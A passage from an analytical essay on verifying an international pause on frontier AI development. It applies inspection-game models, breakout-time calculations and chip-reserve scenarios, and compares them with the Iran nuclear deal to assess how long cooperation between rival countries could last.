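| Change from the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the countries would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
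| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

Each month of delay in restarting brings forward the date when the countries stop cooperating by about four months. If restarting took four months, which is the response time in the running example, they would stop in about month four. Slower growth in computing power pushes the date back. Computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, well below the fourfold a year that Gan assumes, so the main example is probably too pessimistic on this point.

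The date when monitoring can become cheaper depends on when the pause ends. In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that began cheating after month 31.8 could not overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule. Shortening the pause is therefore another possible remedy, which Gan mentions only briefly. With a 25-month pause, the cutoff would be month 18.9. A follower that began cheating after the cutoff could still narrow the gap, but the model does not include a value for that.

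In the last row of the table, the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, which the follower would otherwise do at half the leader's rate. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan then cuts the 10% risk in the payoff table by the same proportion, to 6.8%. A safer pause is worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring.

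That step exaggerates the benefit. The simulated risk fell by only 0.7 percentage points, and each point corresponds to about two months in Gan's figures. Subtracting 0.7 points from the 10% would move the date to just past month 20, not to month 25.5. Gan describes the exercise as an illustration of the size of the effect, not an estimate.

### Why a 32% chance of detection deters

At the least monitoring that deters, the chance of catching a cheater in time is only about 32%. A cheater that succeeds gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 compared with complying, and one that is caught loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches

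0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) = 32%.

Ticket inspection works the same way. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that a passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare if the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking one passenger in 20 is enough.

The calculation also answers part of Iklé's objection to restorative measures. In Gan's example, a cheater that is caught ends up worse off, because it loses an agreement worth more to it than a race. If a government thought a race was nearly as good as the agreement, Iklé's objection would apply again. With R at 2.0 instead of 1.0, the chance of detection would have to be 58% to deter cheating.

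Even a 32% chance of detection may be hard to achieve. The nuclear record loosely suggests that inspectors take four years on average to find cheating. At that rate, they would have only a 22% chance of finding it within 12 months, which is too low to deter a country with these payoffs.

### Why prevention takes far more

Deterrence works on the cheater's expectations and does little to stop a country that cheats anyway. At the threshold, 68% of attempts would succeed. To keep the chance of success below β, monitoring has to reach

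m ≥ ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ w.

Keeping the chance of missing a violation to 10% over a 12-month window requires a rate of 0.19 findings a month, an average wait of about five months. This takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. At Gan's price for monitoring, each country would pay 5.2, twice what the whole agreement is worth. The most monitoring both countries would accept gives a 49% chance of timely detection at the start of the pause. The price would have to fall by more than two-thirds for both to accept enough monitoring for a 90% chance.

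Suppose there is a one in five chance that the rival's leaders will cheat however likely they are to be caught, perhaps because they overestimate their ability to keep it secret. The chance of a successful breakout is about 14% with 32% detection and 2% with 90% detection. A transport company can tolerate some fare dodgers because it collects fines from many others, but a single AI breakout could be irreversible. A halt like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need a detection rate close to 90%.

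### Whether a country would really restart

Monitoring deters nobody unless the other country would respond. In Gan's model a finding leads the compliant country to restart only if a race is worth more to it than continuing to wait (R > S). This holds if

chance of surviving a race × value of the control it regains > extra cost of development + extra risk to everything else it values.

In the main example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the threat is credible. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53% instead of 40% and nothing else changed, the country would prefer to keep waiting. The rival would know this and could cheat without fear of being caught.

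The main example assumes much milder risks than the scenario that supplied its other inputs. In Gan's simulation of that scenario, a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would not restart at that level of risk, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4 the window is too short, so the agreement works for about four months.

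A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to restart development would be credible from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less. The countries would therefore stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring cost half as much.

Relying on the threat to restart development is a serious weakness in an agreement meant to prevent loss of control. The more a government fears the technology, the more it gains from a pause and the less believable its threat becomes. It would need a response to cheating that does not involve racing, such as withholding chip licences or destroying data centres, which Gan does not model.

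### How much the date depends on chosen values

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the results depend heavily on them. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, deterrence would require a 50% chance of detection and cooperation would end around month 11. If control were worth 2, cheating would be no better than complying, but restarting would no longer be worthwhile. The price of monitoring is equally arbitrary, and it counts only resources, leaving out the fear of spying that has made governments resist inspections.

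The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the leader would still reach the final milestone first. Once ahead, the follower can rely only on its own research, which is about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. If only the final milestone mattered, the leader could worry much less about the follower cheating. For cheating by the leader, Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond.

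Some simplifications probably make the dates too late. If a catastrophe could happen before cheating was detected late, or if governments cared less about distant losses, the risk of being caught would deter cheating less, so more monitoring would be needed. The model also covers only a single round of decisions, which may make the dates too early, because countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating. One result changes little with the speed of AI development. When Gan doubles the 18-month period to 36 months, the date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

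Sufficient monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to cheat, both still do best by racing. The model therefore gives conditions under which a pause is possible, but it cannot predict how long a real one would last. The claim that the window shrinks is better supported than the date, because it requires only that the cheater's research capacity grows while the gap stays fixed. Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts for about five years, so its negotiators would need monitoring that became faster or cheaper over time, unless chips stopped accumulating.

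### What earlier inspection games add

Gan's deterrence limit belongs to the older field of inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the first published example to Dresher in 1962, who suggested using it to verify a ban on nuclear tests. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. Krieger similarly calls IAEA inspections effective if compliance is the state's best strategy, a standard that a system can meet even if it would miss two-thirds of violations.

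In Avenhaus's basic model of an arms control treaty, a state complies if the chance of missing a violation is below

1 ÷ (1 + d ÷ b),

where d is its gain from undetected cheating and b its loss if caught. Gan's values of 0.7 and 1.5 give 68%, the same result as before. What Gan adds is a window that shrinks and a limit on what the parties will pay.

Earlier authors also considered timing. Avenhaus and Krieger separate games in which the inspector tries to find a violation as soon as possible from games with a "critical time", after which detection is worthless. The IAEA's conversion times led to the second type. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) was the first paper on when inspections deter a violation that the inspector must find within a critical time, so it is the closest forerunner of Gan's model. In Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (2002), the inspector's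 loss instead grows steadily with each day of delay. That may suit a race better than Gan's all-or-nothing window, because a leader that restarts a month after being overtaken has probably not lost everything.

The older models are more realistic about errors. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas Avenhaus allows for false alarms, which hurt a country that complies and so make compliance less attractive. If a false alarm costs the accused country f and occurs with probability α, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to

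(d + f × α) ÷ (d + b).

With Gan's payoffs, a 10% chance of a false alarm that costs 1 raises it from 32% to 36%.

False alarms also weaken the inspector's incentive to inspect. If every state complied, inspections would produce nothing but false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop, and the states could then cheat. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector commit publicly to a level of inspection before the state decides whether to comply. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), Maschler introduced this idea of inspector leadership. The countries in Gan's model make a similar commitment by paying for monitoring in advance. A real agreement would have to secure funding and inspectors' access for the whole pause, so that a government could not cut them after a few years without incident.

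## Parties with unequal breakout times

Each party to an agreement has to ask how quickly the other could break out and how quickly it could itself follow. The answers can differ so much that the same agreement is safe for one party and unsafe for the other.

Suppose country A has two million declared H100e and country B has 200,000. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes A seven days and B 72. If one of them cheats and the other starts its own run after a delay for detection and decision, then

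cheater's head start = delay + victim's breakout time − cheater's breakout time.

With a detection delay of ten days, if A cheated, it would finish 75 days before B. If B cheated, A would start ten days late and still finish 55 days before B. A can therefore tolerate fairly slow inspections. B would finish 65 days behind a cheating A even if B detected the cheating immediately.

### The debate over nuclear rearmament

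Strategists discussed a similar problem when the United States and the Soviet Union were publicly proposing complete disarmament. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) described how thinking about arms control had begun to treat deterrence as something to improve. "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (Schelling, 1962, Foreign Affairs) extended this reasoning to a world without nuclear weapons, where countries would still know how to make them and a crisis could start a race to rearm. If a short head start would decide that race, each country would be tempted to begin early for fear that the other would, even if both could rebuild equally fast. Schelling wanted disarmament plans to shape the ability to rearm so that a country that started late could still recover. On this view, unequal rebuilding times are tolerable as long as the faster country's lead is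 not decisive.

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that countries give up their nuclear weapons but keep the means to rebuild them within weeks, along with defences against a small hidden arsenal. An attacker would still expect retaliation, but after a delay. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence". It depends on roughly equal rebuilding times, because a country that needed months could not deter one that needed weeks.

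Charles Glaser, a political scientist, replied in "The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament" (1998) that such a balance would be fragile. A hundred extra warheads make little difference between countries that already have thousands in protected bases, but if both countries had disarmed, the first to build ten could have enough to destroy the other's rebuilding plants and make a brief lead permanent. Even countries with equal rebuilding times would therefore compete to shorten them, and a slower country would be insecure from the start.

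All three arguments depend on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive, and the same is true of AI.

### When the follower has almost as many chips

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Gan then gives the follower more research capacity of its own and makes it less dependent on the leader's methods.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress learned from the leader | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the countries would cooperate |
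|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 | never |
| 100% (equal computing power) | 0% | 4.4 | never |

The follower learns more slowly from the leader as the gap closes, but its own research speeds up as it accumulates chips. In the last row, the follower covers six months of the leader's progress in 4.4 months because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. That row assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If it still learned something, it would catch up even sooner.

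Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they would need a catch-up time of only 3.45 months, so an agreement could begin.

A larger lead can make up for a smaller advantage in chips. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, its catch-up time at the start of the pause is

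ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) ÷ κ) ÷ γ,

where L is its lag in months, γ is the monthly growth in research capacity (about 0.058) and κ is its research capacity relative to the leader's. Gan assumes that κ is the square root of the follower's relative computing power. For an agreement to be possible at the start, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal computing power, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

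Finke estimates that China is seven months behind the United States. With that lag, the formula gives a catch-up time of 9.6 months if China has a fifth of the United States' computing power, 6.7 months if it has half and 5.0 months if it has the same amount. Cooperation in Gan's example requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months, so it would fail if China had half as much computing power or more. Chinese developers do learn from American ones, so the real times would be shorter if the model's other assumptions hold.

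### Whether parity makes an agreement safer

By contrast, one of Plan A's principles is to let companies in several countries reach comparable capability so that no project builds an overwhelming lead, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of end point. Suppose both countries advance at the same steady speed and a 12-month lead is decisive. The table gives each country's breakout time in months if it cheats while the other waits.

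| Leader's lead at the start | Leader reaches a decisive lead | Follower overtakes | Follower reaches a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 21 |

If breakout means overtaking the leader, the leader has as much time to respond as the length of its lead, and no time if the countries are equal. But if breakout means either country gaining a decisive lead, each month the leader is ahead gives it one more month to respond and the follower one less. The shorter of the two breakout times is then longest when the countries are equal. Gan's main example cannot show this advantage of parity because it assumes the follower has 12 months to respond however far ahead the leader is.

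Equal rivals still have less time to respond as their chips accumulate. Gan finds that with a decisive lead of 12 months, this time falls to seven months after a year. The rivals would never cooperate if a six-month lead were decisive. They would cooperate until month 5.7 of the pause if the decisive lead were nine months, month 12.4 if it were 12, and month 22.8 if it were 18. The same decline can end the main agreement early. If the leader's breakout time also starts at 12 months and shrinks as it adds chips, cooperation ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

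How long cooperation lasts in Gan's model also depends on the share of control over the future that each country expects from a race. If the leader expected 55% instead of half, the follower would get less from both the agreement and a race. The follower's gain from successful cheating would rise from 0.7 to 0.88, and cooperation would end in month 10.8. If the leader expected 60%, it would end in month 2.9. Unlike parity in computing power, which hurts cooperation, an equal split of these shares lets two countries cooperate longest if they have equal time to respond and are otherwise alike.

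### When the stronger party would join

The model by Aarne and Petrie that gave a 74% threshold for cheating can also apply to unequal rivals. It treats the agreement as a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. The agreement is worth 1 to each country, and winning a race is worth W. Aarne and Petrie think W is at most about 1.5. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put W between 2 and 10, while one content with its position would put it near 1.

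Aarne and Petrie put the risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10% or more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that the risk would be higher without international coordination.

If the risk is high enough, cheating is not worthwhile even for a country that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold for this risk as 1 ÷ W, but their inequality implies 1 − 1 ÷ W. For W = 1.5, the risk has to exceed 33%, not 67%, so the condition is easier to meet than they state.

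Aarne and Petrie argue that a country with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join an agreement. If W is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that country and the agreement is worth only 1, so it would not join. It would join if the risk were above about 17%. At a 10% risk, the weaker country expects only 0.27 from the race, so it could give up part of its share to persuade the leader to join and still be better off. If it gave up a tenth, the agreement would be worth 1.1 to the leader and 0.9 to the weaker country.

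That concession may not be enough to keep the leader from cheating later. If being the first to cheat raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.22. The leader would then need a concession of more than 0.2 to comply, which would still leave the weaker country much better off than in a race. A strong country may therefore need more generous terms to comply with an agreement than to sign it.

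If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the 74% threshold would fall to 68%. Aarne and Petrie's model differs from Gan's on very dangerous races because it gives losing no value. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to keep waiting, because it can survive a rival's victory. In Aarne and Petrie's model, waiting is worth nothing, so the threat to restart is always believable and a higher risk makes the agreement more stable.

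The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think a real agreement might survive a small violation if it brought little advantage and the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. They also acknowledge that a cheater with a large lead could slow down to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which would make cheating more attractive than it is in the model.

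### Plan A's reserve stocks

Forethought's essay on "dry tinder" gives each country's share of Plan A's working chips in 2040 and its share of the cold-storage reserves that countries would use if the deal failed.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | US chips for each Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |
| Reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |

Under the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times as many chips make AI research five times as fast, the United States would do AI research about 1.5 times as fast as China on the working chips and five times as fast on the reserves. If a takeoff on the working chips took the United States two weeks, it would take China three. The United States could then start almost a week after China cheated and still finish first, while China would finish later than a cheating United States even if it started on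 the same day.

Tom Davidson objects that the plan would make China much stronger than it is today. China is well behind in computing power and in developing new algorithms, but under the deal it would nearly catch up in chips, and both countries would publish their algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the working chips, China would have a much better chance of winning the race. If both sides destroyed them, the reserves would restore the American advantage in computing power, but China would keep the algorithms and probably the most advanced chip technology. Davidson also expects China to benefit from its industrial strength, and fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a single global dictator.

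Davidson does not think this is decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. He would still like a version that stays closer to today's balance. It would be harder to persuade China to sign such a version, because the prospect of an enforced tie is one of China's reasons to sign, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The reserves protect the United States only if governments carry out their threat to destroy each other's data centres, which Davidson considers the less likely case. They also reward countries for building as fast as possible before the deal, and a country could use its reserves to break out. If the reserves were as large as the scenario's whole stock in early 2029, the American share would be 160 million H100e, enough to finish the example run in about two hours.

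Inspectors would therefore have to watch the reserves, but a rival that knows where they are can attack them. This is a version of Glaser's problem with rebuilding plants. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar point about Plan A's exposed data centres. Unlike nuclear forces, which can survive a first strike, these sites would give each side a reason to act before it lost them, perhaps during a false alarm.

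### A third party

Rodriguez and Cox say the agreement would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as near-observers and says their membership isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 45% of working chips they would have in 2040.

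A coalition of these countries could also draw on a lot of talent. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It proposes that such countries pool specialised data and the early stages of training, but expects that they would need much more investment to keep up as the frontier advances. A pause would reduce that need for a coalition outside the agreement, because the frontier would stop advancing.

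With three parties, equal shares no longer give equal security, because any two together have twice as many chips as the third. In Plan A, China and the rest of the world would together have 65% of the working chips, almost twice the American share. Davidson warns that China and Europe could together start a takeoff that the United States could not stop. The reserves reverse this balance, because the United States would have four times as much in storage as everyone else combined.

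Countries that host data centres also gain influence. Friedman objects that Plan A treats its hosts, Mongolia and Canada, as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. A host that seized the chips could become a party with a short breakout time.

For countries outside an agreement, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would build on existing export controls to stop the spread of advanced chips. This would lengthen an outsider's breakout time without its consent, but it would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips or bought enough before the controls began.

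### Ways to even out breakout times

Countries A and B could reach equal breakout times if B built more chips or A gave some up. The table assumes equally good algorithms and a ten-day delay before the victim starts its own run.

| Rule | Run by A | Run by B | Head start if A cheats | Head start if B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 7 days | 72 days | 75 days | none |
| B builds up to A's level | 7 days | 7 days | 10 days | 10 days |
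| A cuts down to B's level | 72 days | 72 days | 10 days | 10 days |

Building up and cutting down give the same head start, but only cutting down leaves time to stop the run. After a buildup, either country could finish three days before the other reacted. Governments that fear the capability itself should therefore care more about how long the breakout times are than about whether they are equal.

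Parties with equal numbers of chips may still have unequal breakout times. If B's methods were seven months behind A's and the compute needed for a run fell threefold a year, B would need 1.9 times as many chips as A to finish the run in the same time. A would probably refuse a cap that allowed B that many. Lasting inequality is also hard to accept. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934.

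The parties could stagger their limits so that the leader stops first and the follower narrows the gap. In Gan's main example, a follower that continued for six months would then need only six more to overtake, which is too short to protect the leader because cooperation requires 6.89 months. The parties could instead stagger the end of the agreement. If B could restart 65 days before A, both would finish the example run together, but A would have to wait while B trained, at a time when trust might be lowest.

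With reserve stocks of chips, the parties can make their working stocks more equal while preserving a different balance in case the deal fails. They need not divide the reserves as Plan A does. Equal reserves would give China more reason to carry out its threat against American data centres, though they would strengthen Davidson's objection.

Countries can share the use of AI without sharing the means to build it. In Plan A, people everywhere could use the AI that the deal permits. If those systems stayed in monitored data centres, a weaker country would get more of the benefits without gaining much ability to break out. Sharing algorithms or model weights would increase that ability. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader, or 14.9 months if it learns from the leader at half the rate, and faster learning would shorten the catch-up time.

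## Where the nuclear comparison fails

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because six conditions held, or nearly held, for enriched uranium. They knew how much was enough for a bomb, and physics fixed that amount. The material was scarce and traceable, and the product was an object they could count. Everyone knew what a bomb could do, and each side could work out how close Iran was to having one. None of these conditions holds fully for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and argues that such differences don't make the comparison useless, because researchers also take concepts and warnings from it. This is a fair defence of the ideas of breakout, detection and response, but a weaker defence of the formula, because analysts have to guess each missing input.

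### How much is enough

The significant quantity is partly an administrative choice, but the competing values for plutonium differ only by a factor of two. Reasonable guesses at the compute needed for a dangerous AI capability could differ by a factor of a hundred. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) suggests that governments favour limits on compute because these fit the export controls they already know how to enforce. With such limits, officials can count compute instead of settling the dispute over which uses of AI are dangerous. Daley calls training compute a "warning indicator" and points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer before they answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that even proof that a run stayed below a limit would not show that the limit was set at the right level.

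Hendrycks and colleagues reply that compute is the most robust indicator of AI capabilities, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. This supports the claim that larger runs are generally more dangerous, but negotiators can't use it to determine the size at which a run becomes dangerous.

Analysts can partly repair the measure by giving a range of breakout times. The hidden site of 100,000 H100e in the running example needs six months for construction and later work, plus the time for its run. Breakout takes about 6.5 months if the capability needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 months if it needs 5 × 10²⁶, and four and a half years if it needs 5 × 10²⁷. Suppose analysts give the middle value a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The average breakout time is then about 20 months, but there is a 75% chance that breakout takes 11 months or less. Negotiators should therefore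 plan around the short end of the range. Nuclear analysts also have to choose an end point, but their choice matters less. According to an analysis from the Council for a Livable World, requiring material for two bombs instead of one would double Iran's breakout time.

The uranium needed for a bomb stays the same from year to year, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as research advances. Nuclear knowledge also shortens breakout time. Nobody can erase what Iran has learned, so a return to the 2015 limits would not restore the deal's full value (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). But Iran had to build and install better centrifuges before they could shorten its breakout time, and inspectors could count them. An AI developer can move thousands of chips to a better training method with a software update.

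Regular recalculation would help, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already allows for changes to its thresholds. To keep a published training time from being more than 25% too long, analysts would have to update it every ten weeks if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and every five weeks if it fell tenfold. They would still miss any method that a covert project had discovered and kept secret, so the estimate would also need a safety margin.

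### Chips with lawful uses and models that copy easily

Uranium has a major lawful use as reactor fuel, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched it, and dust from a plant can reveal forbidden enrichment. A chip that has trained a forbidden model, however, looks just like one that has answered customers' questions. Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in which a missile silo is large, fixed and plainly military, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre falls somewhere between the two, since outsiders can see the building but not what it is being used for.

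The case for tracking chips is still fairly strong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking all AI chips now. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that, with serious effort, compliance with rules on data centres could be verified within a few years. One scheme would install dedicated monitoring hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Daley would also require monitoring equipment to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and to show the inspected party what information had left the building.

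Better tracking would make estimates for hidden chips more reliable, but a country's lawful chips would still count towards its capacity for open breakout. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before the 2015 deal and agreed to enrich with 5,060. If a country with two million H100e cut its stock by the same proportion, the example run would take 27 days instead of seven, still far short of a year.

A trained model is also harder to remove than enriched uranium. Iran cut its stock of low-enriched uranium by 98% under the nuclear deal, and inspectors could weigh what remained. Inspectors under an AI agreement could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model, so the agreement could not reliably reverse a capability that a party already has. Stealing a model also saves more work than stealing bomb secrets. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime US bomb project, but the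 Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium, whereas a country that steals a model needs only chips to run it.

That need for chips means an agreement can still offer some protection. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using models whose weights are already public, but think governments could prevent them from substantially modifying these models through further training. Analysts could extend the measure to include the time from having a model to running it on a harmful scale. Limits on chips would still cause delay if serious harm took 100,000 chips, but almost none if it took 16.

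### What a violator would get

The destructive power of a nuclear weapon is known, although a single untested one is of limited use. A more capable AI model might give its owner little advantage. For example, it could pass a hacking test but fail against a well-defended network. It might also escape its developer's control and harm the country that built it.

Gan's model combines state hazard, which comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, with step hazard, which comes from training a stronger one "whose properties nobody yet knows". The two contribute equally to the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's full-speed scenario. A quarter of the total hazard falls in the first 15 of the scenario's 18 months, which implies a 29% chance of catastrophe before AI is halfway up the model's capability scale. These values are assumptions, but they show how a response could arrive before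 breakout is complete and still be too late.

Danger to the violator deters cheating only if the violator believes in it, and Hatz reports that governments have no consensus on AI risk comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. A better solution than relying on this deterrent is to publish two breakout times, one for gaining an advantage over a rival and another, which would often be shorter, for the first training run that might produce an uncontrollable model.

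The violator may not know how close it is to breakout, either. In the nuclear case, both sides could test their assumptions. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States reportedly ran its own Iranian-type centrifuges to check its estimates. But Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI model will be able to do before its developer trains it.

Developers can partly predict how well a model will perform. *The LLM Mirage* describes research at the Chinese company Baidu that found performance improves with model size and training data in a regular mathematical pattern. But such patterns predict a model's average error much better than they predict whether it can carry out a particular attack. A violator could therefore finish a training run and find that the model can't carry out the attack it was meant for.

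Analysts can express this uncertainty as a probability for each date. Suppose each 145-day run at the hidden site has a 50% chance of producing the capability, and the site can test one model while it trains the next. The chance of success is 50% by month 11, 75% by about month 16 and 88% by month 20. Failed runs give inspectors more time. A lawful run could also produce a dangerous capability by accident because of the same uncertainty.

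### Where AI is the easier case

Chip production is easier to monitor than uranium mining, which many countries can do. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a forum post about monitoring data centres, notes that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build the machines that print the most advanced chips. A handful of factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make nearly all of those chips. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count most new advanced chips before they are spread across thousands of buildings. China's growing domestic chip industry weakens this advantage, unless China lets inspectors into its factories too.

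AI training also uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. Belfield cites a 960-megawatt data centre campus next to a nuclear power station and notes that outsiders can detect and monitor both. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on well under a megawatt, while the hidden site in the running example needs about 140. A covert AI project is therefore much easier to notice at first than a covert centrifuge plant, though better algorithms would let later projects use less power.

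Chips also wear out, whereas uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Suppose a fifth of the hidden site's chips fail each year and its owner cannot replace them. After five years about 33,000 of the 100,000 are left, and the run takes 442 days instead of 145. But this calculation assumes that algorithms do not improve. If the compute needed falls by more than a factor of 1.25 a year, better methods outweigh the lost chips, and even the lowest published estimate is a factor of 1.57 a year. Ageing helps an agreement mainly because a long covert project risks detection when it looks for replacement chips.

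### How a headline number shaped the Iran deal

Breakout time had political effects beyond its technical use. In early 2015, Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* predicted that the US Congress would use it as the key measure of any agreement. FPRI (2015) likewise expected this "seemingly tangible metric" to be the administration's main selling point. After the deal, supporters presented the 12-month breakout time as a success, while critics complained that it was too short.

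Breakout time did help negotiators. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* credits it with making proposals easy to compare, but warns that people could take it too far. Beasley and Mehvar (2024), in *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, describe how it became a common measure in the talks. Iran at first resisted the concept, but by the end of 2014 it accepted that the United States would not agree to a breakout time of less than a year. The two sides then disagreed about how to calculate it, partly because the American calculation was secret. In February 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, joined the talks and worked out technical compromises that met the one-year target.

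Opponents of a deal could also use breakout time. According to the Council for a Livable World, American opponents cited it to demand so few centrifuges that Iran would probably refuse, while Iranian hardliners demanded more than any American negotiator could accept. An article in The New York Times in June 2015 put the breakout time under the proposed deal at about three months, compared with President Obama's figure of 12. Scholars at the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, gave the article a mock prize for confusing the debate. After the United States left the deal, Iran used breakout time as leverage, reducing its compliance in 60-day steps to press European governments for economic relief.

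Beasley and Mehvar conclude that negotiators focused too much on measuring breakout time and neglected two problems. Important restrictions in the deal were set to expire on fixed dates, regardless of Iran's conduct or the state of its programme. The deal also failed to bind those who controlled the economic benefits, including later US governments and private companies that feared US sanctions. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove from a single case. Congressional opposition also prevented a more durable treaty, and Iran might have refused permanent limits however negotiators measured the risk.

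An AI agreement would be more exposed to this problem. The two estimates for the Iran deal differed by a factor of four, while those for the hidden site range from 6.5 months to four and a half years, a factor of about eight. Each side could choose the assumptions that suited it. If legislators demanded a breakout time of "one year", negotiators might bargain over chip numbers, because they are easy to put into the formula, and neglect secret research or the time governments need to respond. A War on the Rocks article about the Iran talks recommends judging a deal as a whole, including its monitoring and the other side's ability to react.

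### Alternatives to breakout time

One alternative measure is the largest violation that monitoring could miss. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a proposal in which inspectors pick pieces of a data centre's work at random and have computers in a sealed room repeat them. If n random checks find no violation, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 3 ÷ n of the work breaks the rules, because if that share did, the chance of every check missing it would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. The limit is 1% after 300 checks and 0.03% after 10,000.

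For a country with two million declared H100e, 1% is equivalent to 20,000 chips, which would take about two years to complete the example run. At 0.03%, the equivalent of 600 chips would take 66 years. The proposal doesn't cover hidden sites. It is meant for checking models' answers to users, and the post only speculates that inspectors could adapt it to training.

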